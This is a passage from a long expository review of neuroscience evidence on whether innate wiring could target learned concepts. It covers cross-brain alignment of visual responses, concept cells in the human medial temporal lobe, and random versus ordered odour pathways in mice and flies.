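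Another approach uses an artificial neural network to convert activity between brains. In *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, Wang, Ho and colleagues (2025) first trained a decoder on one person, the target. The decoder used the target's brain activity to predict how an image-recognition network would represent the picture the target was seeing. They then trained a converter to turn the brain activity of a second person, the source, into a pattern for the target's brain. They adjusted the converter until the target's decoder correctly predicted the network's representation of what the source had seen.

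The conversion was about as accurate when the two people saw pictures from entirely separate categories during training as when they saw the same ones. The researchers could also use the target's decoder to reconstruct recognisable images of what the source was looking at. The method uses the network's descriptions of the pictures in place of shared stimuli, so it still requires a record of which picture each person saw.

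Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, studied the same eight people as Gauthaman and colleagues. They found the rotations without a network's description of the pictures, using only pictures that one person had seen and the others had not. First they trained a separate encoder for each person, which compressed the brain's responses into a shorter list of numbers. They trained it to give similar lists when the same picture appeared again, so that it kept the stable part of the response and dropped the noise.

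Each person's pictures then formed a cloud of points. The software grouped each cloud into clusters and matched two people's clusters by their relative positions. If one person had two clusters close together and a third far away, for example, it looked for a similar arrangement in the other person's cloud. These tentative matches gave a first rotation, which the software improved in repeated rounds. Finally, it adjusted the rotations to be consistent across all eight people, so that going from the first person to the second and then to the third gave nearly the same result as going straight from the first to the third.

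The researchers tested the rotations on 515 held-back pictures that everyone had seen. After rotation, the software's first choice for the matching picture in another person's responses was correct 82% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. When the researchers compared the compressed brain responses directly, without their encoder or any alignment, the first choice was correct 0.7% of the time. Rotations fitted to one pair of people at a time, using pictures that both had seen, reached 88%, so shared pictures would have added little.

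This is strong evidence that people's visual responses have a very similar geometry, but weaker evidence that the geometry is the same in detail, because picking the right picture from 515 doesn't require every distance to match. The correlation between two people's tables of distances averaged 0.63. Noise must account for some of the gap between that and a perfect correlation, since even two sets of responses from the same person correlated at only about 0.6 at best. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues point out that all eight encoders had the same design and training goal, which may have made the results more alike than the brains are. The work on shared dimensions relies mainly on the same eight people, so the two studies aren't independent.

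People may share a similarity structure because their visual systems learn from a similar world. Artificial networks with very different designs also share some dimensions, and Chen and Bonner (2025) found in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* that the shared dimensions are the most similar to those in the brain.

A shared similarity structure is not enough to set the weights of a fixed readout. The software could match pictures by their relations alone because it had thousands of responses from each person, all from brains that had already learned to see. The rotation it found differed for each person, so weights that suit one brain would be wrong for another.

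### Where the similarities themselves differ

A rotation can remove the differences between two people's activity patterns only if the distances between patterns are the same in both people. If Anna's pattern for her bicycle is close to her pattern for her car, and Ben's two patterns are far apart, no rotation will make both of Anna's patterns match Ben's.

Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, looked for such differences. On two days, volunteers viewed photographs from their own lives and unfamiliar ones. The researchers compared the geometry of the volunteers' brain responses between days and between people. The geometry was stable across days and unique to each person in both the early visual cortex and the inferior temporal cortex, an area further forward that helps to recognise objects.

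The volunteers also judged how similar the objects were, and the geometry in the inferior temporal cortex predicted their judgments. For personally meaningful objects, it also predicted how one person's judgments differed from everyone else's. This makes it unlikely that the differences between people came only from quirks in their scans. According to *Do you see what I see* (2014), an account by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, the differences matter for "brain function and subjective experience".

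The same can be true of ordinary objects that have no personal history. In *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, Ferko, Blumenthal and colleagues asked 23 people to arrange pictures on a screen so that similar-looking ones were close together. The pictures showed ten categories of object, with four examples of each. One person's arrangement correlated with the average of the others' at 0.54 to 0.81, and agreement was lowest for the most similar objects. In the scanner, people were more likely to confuse two objects that they had placed close together than two that others had. Individual differences in these judgments were most apparent in the perirhinal cortex and part of the entorhinal cortex, two areas of the inner temporal lobe that receive information from the visual regions.

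These differences are moderate, since even the least typical person agreed fairly well with the rest. But people seem to agree less in the cases where a pointer to an individual would most need agreement. They largely agree that a dog is more like a cat than a hammer, but they agree less about how two similar things compare. A sister is both personally meaningful and one of many similar items, though neither study tested relatives.

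**Abstract words.** *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* (Wang and Bi, 2021) compared 20 adults on 90 words, using both their ratings of how the words relate to each other and their brain activity. On both measures, people differed more as the words became more abstract. Wang and Bi suggest this is because words differ in how much they depend on sensory experience and how much on language. For example, two people who have handled hammers have had much the same experience of them, but they may have learned "justice" from very different conversations.

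Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, found the opposite, that brain activity was more consistent between people for abstract nouns than for concrete ones. They combined three experiments, with 44, 44 and 23 people and 806 nouns in all. In the default mode network, a set of areas active in memory and in thinking about other people, the correlation between a word's concreteness and its consistency was −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38 in the three experiments. It remained negative after the team accounted for how common and how long the words were and how early children learn them. The team suggests that abstract words draw on social and emotional experience, which people may share as much as they share the experience of seeing objects such as hammers.

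The newer study is much larger, but it is a conference poster, and it compared how activity was spread over the brain rather than how the words relate to each other. A word could activate the same areas in everyone and still be close to different words in different people. In *Neural Representations of Concreteness and Concrete Concepts Are Specific to the Individual*, Botch and Finn (2024) scanned people listening to four stories and found that the way a brain represents concreteness was consistent from story to story but fairly specific to the person. For now, abstractness is a poor guide to which concepts would be hardest to find in a new brain.

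**Language and social knowledge.** Researchers have found far fewer dimensions in responses to sentences than in responses to pictures. Tuckute (2025) looked for components of sentence responses that generalise across people, and only two clearly did. They correspond to how difficult a sentence is to process and how abstract its meaning is, and together they explained about 32% of the explainable variance. The other 68% isn't necessarily unique to each person, since a larger experiment might find more shared components, as experiments with more pictures did for vision. But difficulty and abstractness would help little in finding a particular concept.

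*Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* (2025) uses brain activity from 24 people listening to the same stories to reconstruct how each person's brain represented hundreds of concepts. The representations differed systematically between people, most of all in regions that represent social information. This makes a pointer to the sister less plausible, because the concept of a sister is largely social. It also seems to conflict with the idea that social experience makes abstract words more consistent, although the study behind that idea measured something different.

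Haxby and colleagues argue that the differences remaining after hyperalignment are more than noise that the rotations failed to remove, because they were more reliable from one set of scans to another than the differences before alignment. The remaining differences also predict intelligence. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* (Feilong, Guntupalli and Haxby, 2021) analysed scans of 876 people who had taken ten cognitive tests. Fine patterns of connectivity in a single region predicted an average of 27.3% of the variance in general intelligence after hyperalignment, compared with 17.6% before it. Coarse connectivity between whole regions predicted 14.9%. So people's brains differ in the layout of their fine patterns and, to a smaller extent, in the information those patterns carry.

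### What voxels can't show about neurons

Haxby and colleagues conclude from this work that brains have in common the information in a population of neurons, and that the response of any single neuron or voxel is secondary. They compare this to language, in which different words and grammar can express the same meaning. The results support their conclusion for voxels, but less directly for neurons, because each voxel is an average over many thousands of them.

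If the same number of neurons in each voxel fire for the sister as for the brother, the two will be at the same point in the geometry that the scanner measures, even if their patterns of neural activity are very different.

Averaging can also hide a difference between two people. In the earlier example of Anna's and Ben's siblings, Ben's code was Anna's with the neurons' roles exchanged. Exchanging roles leaves all the distances between activity patterns unchanged, so it is a special case of the rotations and reflections that hyperalignment allows. If the neurons that exchange roles are all in the same voxel, the scanner detects no difference, and hyperalignment has nothing to correct.

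The layout of neurons may also be more alike across brains than the voxels suggest. The scanner's grid lines up differently with each brain, and the blood vessels that produce its signal are arranged differently too. Some of the mismatch that hyperalignment corrects may come from these differences. A literal rotation also describes neurons less well than voxels, because a neuron can't have a negative firing rate, which rules out many rotated codes that are mathematically possible.

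Gauthaman and colleagues note that in recordings of individual neurons from the first visual area of the mouse, the variation is spread over many dimensions, much as it is in human voxels. They also warn that two brains can spread their variation in the same way even if their dimensions represent different things. The resemblance therefore doesn't establish that a neuron in one mouse has a counterpart in another, let alone that a neuron in Anna's brain has one in Ben's.

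## Concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe

Only electrode recordings can show whether a neuron in Anna's brain has a counterpart in Ben's. Most of the relevant human recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, the amygdala (important in emotion), the entorhinal cortex and the parahippocampal cortex. People need this region to form lasting memories of facts and events. A *concept cell* is a neuron there that responds to one person, place or thing across different pictures and names. If any neurons fire specifically for a person's sister, concept cells are the most likely candidates, and a hardwired pointer would have to connect to them.

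### Finding what a neuron responds to

The volunteers are again epilepsy patients with depth electrodes. The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) reports that they stay in hospital for a few days to a couple of weeks while doctors wait for seizures, which leaves time for several experiments.

Researchers can't know in advance what a neuron will respond to, so they begin with a screening session. The patient sees about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and often their own relatives and friends. Each picture appears six times, for one second each time, and the patient presses a key to indicate whether it shows a person. Software then sorts the spikes on each wire by their shape, which differs between neurons. Without this sorting, researchers would miss many of the most selective neurons, which fire so rarely that their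 neighbours' spikes obscure theirs.

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded 993 units in eight patients for their 2005 paper, *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. After the screening, they showed three to eight pictures of each person or thing that had evoked a response. They counted a response only if a unit fired at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared and exceeded its usual firing by five standard deviations. By this strict standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and each of these responded, on average, to fewer than 3% of the pictures.

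One neuron in the left hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron in the right hippocampus responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. It also responded to her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other people in that role. A third patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a unit in the left hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". Its response therefore matched what the patient believed the buildings were.

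To test whether a unit preferred one person or thing, the researchers measured how well its firing separated pictures of that person or thing from all the others. They repeated the test with 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. In 51 units, firing separated the real group better than any of the random ones. Of these units, 38 preferred a person, six a landmark, five an animal and two a food. Only eight of the 132 responsive units also responded selectively to a written name.

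Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that the brain has "grandmother cells", each of which represents only one person. Some of their units responded to two different people. And if each neuron had only one preferred subject, a set of about 100 pictures would almost never include that subject.

### How common concept cells are

The share of neurons that count as concept cells depends on the test. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, cite two studies in which 72% and 77% of selective neurons responded to different pictures of the same thing. In an earlier study by their own group, which required more abstraction, the figure was 53%.

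Written names are a harder test because they look nothing like faces. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, November 2026) reports recordings of 1,415 units in 17 patients. Of these units, 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures, and 86 of those also responded to its written name.

| Area | Units that responded to one picture | Also responded to the name |
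|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 98 | 31 (32%) |
| Amygdala | 93 | 40 (43%) |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 123 | 15 (12%) |
| All three | 314 | 86 (27%) |

The 86 concept cells make up 6% of all the units. The true share could be much higher, because a unit that didn't respond to anything might respond to a concept the researchers didn't show.

The patients also learned a story that linked their pictures, then recited it from memory. In the hippocampus and amygdala, concept cells fired more in the five seconds before the picture they respond to appeared on the screen. Thinking of the person or thing was therefore enough to activate them, which would also have to be true of a neuron for "sister". The responses also lasted from one morning to the next, but a hardwired pointer would have to work for decades.

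### Which neuron responds to which concept

Examples in the 2014 review suggest that neighbouring neurons in the medial temporal lobe do not respond to related concepts in the way that neighbouring neurons in visual areas respond to nearby points of the visual field. On one wire in the left hippocampus, one neuron responded to Vladimir Putin and another to the Taj Mahal. In another recording, also from a wire in the left hippocampus, one unit responded to the patient and his daughter, and a neuron beside it responded to the Beatles guitarist George Harrison.

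De Falco, Ison and colleagues tested this formally in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (2016). They rated how closely two things are associated by how often they appear together on the web. On 72 electrodes that each picked up at least two responsive units, neighbouring units responded to things that were no more closely associated than other pairs of pictures. The test could have missed a weak order, but they found no sign of the clustering that makes face and place regions visible to a scanner.

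Evolution could not have built in responses to many of the people these neurons fire for. One neuron in the same study fired for three of the patient's relatives and two celebrities. Another fired for two of the researchers running the experiments but not for a third. The patients had not known the researchers before their hospital stay, so a neuron can start responding to a new person within days or weeks.

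Neurons can acquire new responses even faster. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) first found neurons that responded to one picture of a pair, such as a person, but not to the other, such as a landmark. They then showed the patients composite pictures of the person at the landmark. One hippocampal neuron initially fired 13.1 times a second for a relative of the patient and 3.6 times for the Eiffel Tower, which was no higher than its usual rate. The patient learned the pairing after seeing the composite once, and the neuron then fired 7.6 times a second for the tower alone while still responding to the relative.

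Of 51 units that responded to a picture at the start, 21 began responding to the picture paired with it too, but not to the other pictures. The experiment usually took 25 to 30 minutes. Learning widened the tuning of neurons that were already responsive, and there was no sign that it recruited unresponsive ones. Of 562 units that had responded to no picture, only 12 began to respond to any, fewer than expected by chance.

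The Eiffel Tower might have activated the neuron by reminding the patient of the relative. However, Arruda and Quian Quiroga report in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (2026) that in about half the cases, the new response began as quickly as the original one. They take this as evidence that the neuron's own tuning had changed, since a reminder should take longer. Reminders could still explain some of the other cases.

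Within one person, neurons aren't assigned to concepts completely at random. De Falco and colleagues found that when a neuron responds to several things, those things tend to be related. A neuron that responded to one picture had about a 4% chance of responding to a closely associated one and about a 1% chance of responding to a weakly associated one. The patients' own ratings of what belonged together fitted the responses better than association scores from the web did, at least for clearly separated single neurons. So knowing one of a neuron's concepts helps predict its others, but which concepts go together depends partly on that person's life.

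These findings rule out a fixed spatial map more firmly than they rule out chemical labels, which could mark scattered neurons. But nobody has found a label on the neurons that will later respond to the sister. The recordings make such a label seem unlikely, since neurons in this region start responding to new and unrelated people and places within minutes.

### How many neurons respond to one concept

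Nobody can record every neuron in the medial temporal lobe, but the recordings allow a statistical estimate. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated the *sparseness*, a, which is the probability that a neuron responds to a randomly chosen thing. Suppose a neuron responds to r out of n pictures. If every value of a from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the probability density of a is now

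f(a) = (n + 1) × C(n, r) × aʳ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʳ

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r pictures from n. For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value of a is 1%. The curve is wide, though, and its mean is about 2%. Neurons that don't respond at all provide evidence for a lower value, so the team extended the calculation to cover all the units recorded together in a session.

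They applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. The mean estimate was 0.54% with the response threshold of five standard deviations and 1.2% with a threshold of three. They concluded that the true value is most likely between 0.2% and 1%.

The medial temporal lobes on both sides contain roughly a billion neurons. At a sparseness of 0.54%, a typical picture would activate about 5 million of them. If an adult can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 different things, each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. A concept cell that seems to respond only to Jennifer Aniston would then also respond to dozens of other things that the patient never saw during the experiment.

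To make this estimate, Waydo and colleagues treated each neuron as either responding or not, and assumed that neurons respond independently and all have the same sparseness. The last assumption looks doubtful. For a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures, the model predicts about 16 responsive units, but the observed average was about 8. The number of pictures that evoked a response was close to the prediction, so the responses seem to have been concentrated in fewer neurons than the model predicts.

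The estimate also depends on which neurons and pictures were sampled. More than 100 neurons may lie within range of an electrode, yet researchers usually identify only one to five, probably because the rest are silent. Including the silent ones would lower the estimate. Using less familiar pictures might also lower it, since the patients saw mostly people and places they knew. But some of the recorded neurons may have nothing to do with recognising things, and when the team left out half of the unresponsive units, the estimate rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. Overall, the team regards its figures as an upper bound.

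The exact number doesn't change the consequences for a hardwired pointer. Suppose a readout connects to 10,000 medial temporal neurons before birth, with no information about which will later respond to whom. At a sparseness of 0.54%, about 54 of them will fire for the sister, about 54 mostly different ones for the brother, and about 54 for the neighbour. With equal weights, the readout's sum will be much the same for all three. Learning could strengthen the connections from the sister's 54, but genes could do so only if those neurons were identifiable in advance.

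Copying the connections from a brain in which they work wouldn't help either. A neuron that responds to Halle Berry in one patient has no known counterpart in another, and a neuron at the same place in the second patient's hippocampus could just as well respond to the Taj Mahal. This is an inference, because surgeons can't place wires beside the "same" neuron in two people. But for such counterparts to exist, neurons would need some order that is shared between people despite differences in what they know, and there is no sign of one among the neurons that respond to individual people and things.

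### Whether some cells respond to visual features

Researchers disagree about whether all this selectivity reflects concepts. A face-selective area of the cortex represents visual features, such as the shape of a face, and a medial temporal neuron could respond to a particular combination of those features. It would then fire for different people who look alike.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this case for faces in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*. They recorded 2,048 neurons while 12 patients looked at celebrity faces, according to WashU's *Researchers identify brain cells key to facial recognition*. Much of the same group then tested objects in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, 15 patients viewed 500 photographs of 50 kinds of object. The researchers used an image-recognition network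 to place the photographs on a flat map, with similar-looking ones close together. Of 874 neurons, 89 each responded more strongly to photographs from a particular region of the map.

Some of these neurons responded to how a picture looked rather than to the category of object in it. One that responded to chairs also responded to a picture of apples in a room, which the network had placed among the indoor scenes with chairs. But appearance didn't explain all the responses. Of 82 neurons that responded to several kinds of object, 45 responded to kinds that lay together on the map, and the other 37 to kinds scattered across it.

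Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject this interpretation of the face study. They argue that many of the responses could be false positives, because each picture appeared only once and a response had to exceed the baseline by only two standard deviations. They also note that the neurons took 438 milliseconds to respond to single identities, which is slow for visual perception. Conceptual relationships could produce the same pattern, since people with similar faces on the map may also be associated in a patient's mind. In their example, a neuron fired for the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not for the films' star, Sylvester Stallone.

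The false-positive objection is less convincing for the object study, which found the same kind of tuning in four experiments with 3,173 neurons in total. Some medial temporal neurons probably respond to visual features, but feature tuning can't explain why a neuron responds to both a face and a written name. De Falco and colleagues also found that association explained their neurons' responses better than visual similarity did. The two camps may be describing partly different neurons, because they use such different criteria for a response.

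If the feature account is right, the code in this region would be somewhat more predictable from what a person sees, but this would help a hardwired pointer only a little. Genes would still have to direct the pointer to the neurons tuned to the relevant features, and those neurons would also respond to strangers who resemble the sister.

### Whether context changes the response

Researchers also disagree about whether a neuron keeps responding to its concept when the situation changes. In rats and monkeys, many hippocampal neurons respond differently in a new environment or task. If human concept cells did the same, a fixed readout might detect the sister at home but not at work.

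Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether units respond differently to the same person or place in different stories. They recorded 737 units in nine patients, who learned and recalled four short stories, two about each of two people or places. In one story, Jackie Chan was at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas, and in another he was in a quite different setting. Of the 33 units that responded to one of the people or places, only one responded differently depending on the story. None of the 22 units that the researchers could still test during recall did so. A computer using the activity of all the units together identified the person or place 84% of the time. It identified the story only 46% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time.

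In *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view. In experiments that support this view, some neurons fire both when patients imagine a distinctive episode and when they later recall it. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that such a neuron may simply respond to a person or thing in the episode. Ruling this out would require two episodes with the same person, which the four stories provided.

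A neuron's response may depend more on the task than on the story. Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, recorded neurons in five patients as they first watched for repeated pictures and then hunted for treasure on a virtual beach. Some neurons responded to pictures in both tasks, while others responded to pictures in the first task and to the order of the treasure chests in the second. This is compatible with the story result, because a neuron could change its response between tasks and still respond to Jackie Chan in every story about him. But the change between tasks suggests that a neuron's activity doesn't always have the same meaning, which would be a problem for a readout that can't take the task into account.

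Attention can also activate a concept cell without its preferred picture. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) studied 61 concept cells while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of the cells also responded to other pictures, but only when the task required a comparison with the cell's preferred concept. This fits the evidence from recall, in which thinking of the concept was enough to activate the cell.

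### What is still predictable

Researchers find some order when they look at many neurons together. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who viewed ten pictures from each of ten categories. A computer trained on the activity patterns for some members of a category could recognise the category of new ones. As with the voxel patterns in the visual cortex, related things have related codes, but this similarity doesn't determine which neurons carry the codes.

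Neurons in the parahippocampal cortex have more predictable preferences. They tend to respond to scenes, and more strongly to outdoor than to indoor ones, according to Arruda and Quian Quiroga. Neurons with these preferences also cluster together, unlike the concept cells of the hippocampus. Mackay and colleagues found that the responses of 8.8% of parahippocampal neurons depended on where a picture appeared on a three-by-three grid, a much larger share than in the hippocampus or amygdala.

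An axon that grew into this area would therefore probably reach neurons that respond to places. These neurons often respond to several different places. One responded to a house, the Tower of Pisa, the Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower. It also responded to a horse running on grass, perhaps because the picture looked like an outdoor scene.

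## Random odour codes and the separate pathway for innate odour responses

Researchers can trace much of the wiring behind smell in mice and flies, whereas nobody can trace how a concept cell in a patient came to respond to Jennifer Aniston. Mice and flies have to learn what most odours mean, but they react to a few without learning. For example, a laboratory mouse avoids the smell of a fox although it has never met one. Learned and innate responses depend largely on different brain areas, which receive the same signals from the nose through differently arranged connections.

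### From the nose to the brain of a mouse

Each sensory neuron in a mouse's nose makes one of about a thousand types of odour receptor. Neurons with the same receptor are scattered through the lining of the nose, but their axons converge on the same two glomeruli, small round clusters of synapses in the olfactory bulb at the front of the brain. According to Root, Denny and colleagues (2014), in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odor-driven behavior*, these glomeruli have the same positions in every mouse. A receptor gene therefore links certain molecules in the air to a fixed place in the brain.

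Most odours activate several types of receptor, and a single odour may activate as many as 100 glomeruli. The combination of active glomeruli identifies the odour. According to *Sensory maps in the olfactory cortex* (2011), about 20 to 50 neurons carry the signal from each glomerulus to the next stage. Their axons go to at least five regions. The two most relevant here are the piriform cortex, which is the largest part of the olfactory cortex, and the posterolateral cortical amygdala (hereafter "cortical amygdala"), a small area on the underside of the brain.

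In 2011, Sosulski and colleagues traced the axons that leave individual glomeruli. In the piriform cortex, the axons from one glomerulus spread over the whole area with no visible preference for any part of it. In the cortical amygdala, they ended in broad patches that lay in the same place from mouse to mouse. Miyamichi, Amat and colleagues (2011), in *Cortical representations of olfactory input by trans-synaptic tracing*, traced connections from the cortex back to the bulb and found that the cortical amygdala receives most of its input from the upper part of the bulb, whereas the piriform cortex receives input from the whole bulb without obvious bias. Root and colleagues cite evidence that the glomeruli that drive innate reactions also lie in the upper part.

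The activity of piriform neurons fits this scattered wiring. In 2009, Stettler and Axel found that an odour activates neurons across the piriform cortex in no apparent spatial order, and *Odor identity coding by distributed ensembles of neurons in the mouse olfactory cortex* cites several other studies with the same result. Neighbouring piriform neurons can respond to quite different odours, much as neighbouring concept cells can respond to unrelated people.

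### Giving arbitrary neurons a meaning

If each piriform neuron collects signals from a random set of glomeruli, its meaning can't be innate, because the neuron at the same spot in another mouse would respond to different odours. The meaning would have to be learned, and any group of piriform neurons should work equally well for learning any association.

Choi and colleagues (2011) tested this without odours. They gave a small, arbitrarily chosen group of piriform neurons channelrhodopsin, a protein that makes a neuron fire when light shines on it. Then they switched on the light while the mouse received either a reward or an electric shock. After training, the light alone triggered behaviour suited to something pleasant if it had been paired with reward, or to something unpleasant if it had been paired with shock. This worked for groups in several parts of the piriform cortex. Mice could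 also learn a separate response to each of two such groups.

Choi and colleagues concluded that the position of neurons in the piriform cortex doesn't encode either an odour's identity or the behaviour it should produce. Their experiment shows what piriform neurons can learn to trigger, not how they normally do it, because light makes all the chosen neurons fire together in a way that no natural odour quite does. But it is hard to see how arbitrary groups of neurons could take on opposite meanings so readily if most piriform neurons already had built-in ones.

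An innate circuit with fixed connections to a few hundred piriform neurons would respond to different odours in different mice, just as the readout in the earlier example detected Anna's sister but Ben's brother.

### The pathway for innate reactions

In their study of the cortical amygdala, Root and colleagues put mice in a chamber divided into four quarters and filled one quarter with an odour. A mouse with no preference would spend 25% of its time there. Untrained mice spent about 4% of their time in the quarter when the odour was TMT, a substance in fox secretions, and about 37% when it was 2-phenylethanol, a component of rose oil. Most of the odours made hardly any difference, so mice have these innate reactions to only a small part of what they can smell.

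The researchers then gave neurons in the olfactory bulb a protein that silences them under light, and lit only the ends of their axons in the cortical amygdala. These mice spent about 9% of their time in the quarter with TMT when the light was off and 23%, close to chance, when it was on. The light also abolished their attraction to 2-phenylethanol, and both reactions returned once it was off. Silencing the axons in the piriform cortex did not reduce avoidance of TMT, but Root and colleagues caution that the light may have reached too few of those axons because they spread widely.

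A further experiment made neurons sensitive to light only if an odour had recently activated them. Switching on the neurons that had responded to TMT made mice avoid the lit quarter, although it had no smell. Switching on those that had responded to 2-phenylethanol attracted mice to it, and switching on those that had responded to a neutral odour had no effect. Only 4% of the neurons labelled with 2-phenylethanol also responded to TMT. Neurons that responded to the attractive odours were most common towards the back of the area, while the unpleasant odours also activated neurons near the front.

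These results suggest that the piriform cortex has random inputs and learned meanings, while the cortical amygdala has ordered inputs and innate meanings. If the two regions were divided this cleanly, activity in the cortical amygdala should differ in kind from piriform activity and reflect *valence*, meaning whether a stimulus attracts or repels.

### Odour identity without valence

Iurilli and Datta (2017), in *Population Coding in an Innately Relevant Olfactory Area*, recorded neurons in the cortical amygdala and the piriform cortex and found the two areas surprisingly alike. Groups of neurons in each area distinguished odours equally well, with similar tuning and reliability, and in both areas the identity of an odour was encoded in the pattern of activity across many neurons. The cortical amygdala evidently doesn't use a simpler code than the piriform cortex, despite its ordered inputs.

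This seemed to contradict the earlier finding that pleasant and unpleasant odours activate different parts of the area, but the two methods work on different timescales. The labelling technique picks out neurons that were strongly active over several minutes, whereas Iurilli and Datta gave each odour for only two seconds, mixed in with others. They also recorded mostly from the middle of the area.

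Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, tried to settle the matter with longer exposures. They used a microscope and a protein that glows in active neurons to record 345 neurons in the front and back of the cortical amygdala in 13 mice. Each mouse smelled two attractive, two neutral and two repellent odours, in blocks of 20 five-second presentations. About a third of the neurons responded to exactly one odour and 10% to two. Most of the rest responded to none.

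For each neuron, the researchers calculated a valence score

V = (response to attractive odours − response to repellent odours) / total response

Neurons that encode valence would have scores far from zero, and the front and back would lean in opposite directions. Neurons at the front leaned slightly towards the repellent odours, but their difference from those at the back was not statistically significant. A computer could identify the odour from the activity of many neurons together, but when it made mistakes, it was no more likely to confuse two odours of the same valence than two of opposite valence. If the code were organised by valence, the computer would have confused rose and peanut oil, which both attract mice, with each other more often than with fox.

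Individual neurons were also unreliable, and most responded to an odour on fewer than half of its presentations. Yet after the first two presentations, the share of neurons that responded to any given presentation stayed at roughly 5 to 10%. A circuit would therefore get a steadier signal by adding up the responses of many neurons than by relying on one, which would often fail to respond to the odour.

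Stimulating the same area gave a very different result. When Howe and colleagues activated neurons with light, those at the front made mice avoid the quarter of a chamber where they were stimulated, and those at the back attracted them to it, with a gradual change in between. The stimulation did not change how much the mice moved or how anxious they seemed. In one version, they activated only neurons that TMT had labelled, probably a few hundred in each mouse. Those at the front again caused avoidance, but those at the back caused attraction, even though TMT repels mice.

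A neuron's position in this area therefore predicts how its activity affects the mouse's behaviour much better than it predicts which odours activate it. This is because neurons at the front send their axons mainly to the medial amygdala, while those at the back send theirs mainly to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Manipulating the first set of connections changed avoidance, and manipulating the second changed attraction. Neurons at the front and back also use different genes. The gene for one protein that loads the transmitter glutamate into vesicles was active in 88% of the labelled neurons at the front, and the gene for a related protein was active in 97% of those at the back. Differences like these could help growing axons find the right targets.

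It remains unclear how TMT produces avoidance if it activates neurons with both effects. Root and colleagues would answer that it activates more of them at the front than a pleasant odour does. Their experiment supports this, since switching on the TMT neurons across the area caused avoidance overall. Howe and colleagues found no such imbalance in their recordings, but they recorded only about 27 neurons per mouse, so they could easily have missed a modest imbalance across thousands of neurons. Their mice also had their heads fixed in place and showed no odour-specific attraction or avoidance during the recordings.

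Howe and colleagues describe the circuit as a mixture of two designs. In a *labelled line*, signals about one kind of stimulus have their own channel from the sense organ to the behaviour. In a *divergent path*, an area receives many kinds of signal and sends them on to different targets. The cortical amygdala has features of both, so even an innate response can pass through a stage where the code is distributed over many neurons. Genes seem to fix the broad patterns of input from the bulb, the neurons' molecular types and their outputs. Fixing these does not require knowing in advance what a mouse will learn, because TMT activates the same receptors in every mouse.

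### Ordered outputs from the piriform cortex

The piriform cortex isn't entirely random either. Chen and Wilson (2026), in *Spatial segregation of piriform output neurons toward cognitive and emotional networks*, injected coloured tracers into two of its targets in rats: the basolateral amygdala, which helps to link stimuli with emotional responses, and part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to judge how much something is worth pursuing. The tracers travelled back along the axons and marked the neurons that project to each target.

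Neurons that project to the basolateral amygdala were mostly in the rear division of the piriform cortex (73%), with only 3% at the very front. Those that project to the orbitofrontal cortex were concentrated towards the front. The two kinds were side by side in some places, but fewer than 0.1% of the marked neurons carried both tracers. The true overlap could be somewhat higher, since a tracer marks only neurons whose axons reach the injected spot, but the two populations are clearly distinct.

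Axons from the rear of the piriform cortex grow fairly predictably to the amygdala, but the odours that make each axon fire depend on the scattered inputs to its neuron. Genes can therefore specify that the amygdala receives information about smells without specifying which neurons respond to which smell.

### The same division in the fly

Flies can be studied in much finer detail because they have few enough neurons for researchers to map every connection and find the same type of cell in one animal after another. Their olfactory system resembles the mouse's. *Drosophila olfaction* (Benton, 2022) describes how each of the fly's roughly 50 types of smell neuron sends its axons to its own glomerulus. Projection neurons carry the signals on to the mushroom body, which stores learned associations with odours, and the lateral horn, which handles innate reactions. Researchers often compare these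 areas to the piriform cortex and the cortical amygdala, respectively, though flies and mice probably evolved their similar arrangements separately.

The principal neurons of the mushroom body are the Kenyon cells. Each one receives input from about seven projection neurons, and the combination looks largely random. If all seven come from different types, the number of possible combinations is

C(50, 7) = 50! / (7! × 43!) = 99,884,400

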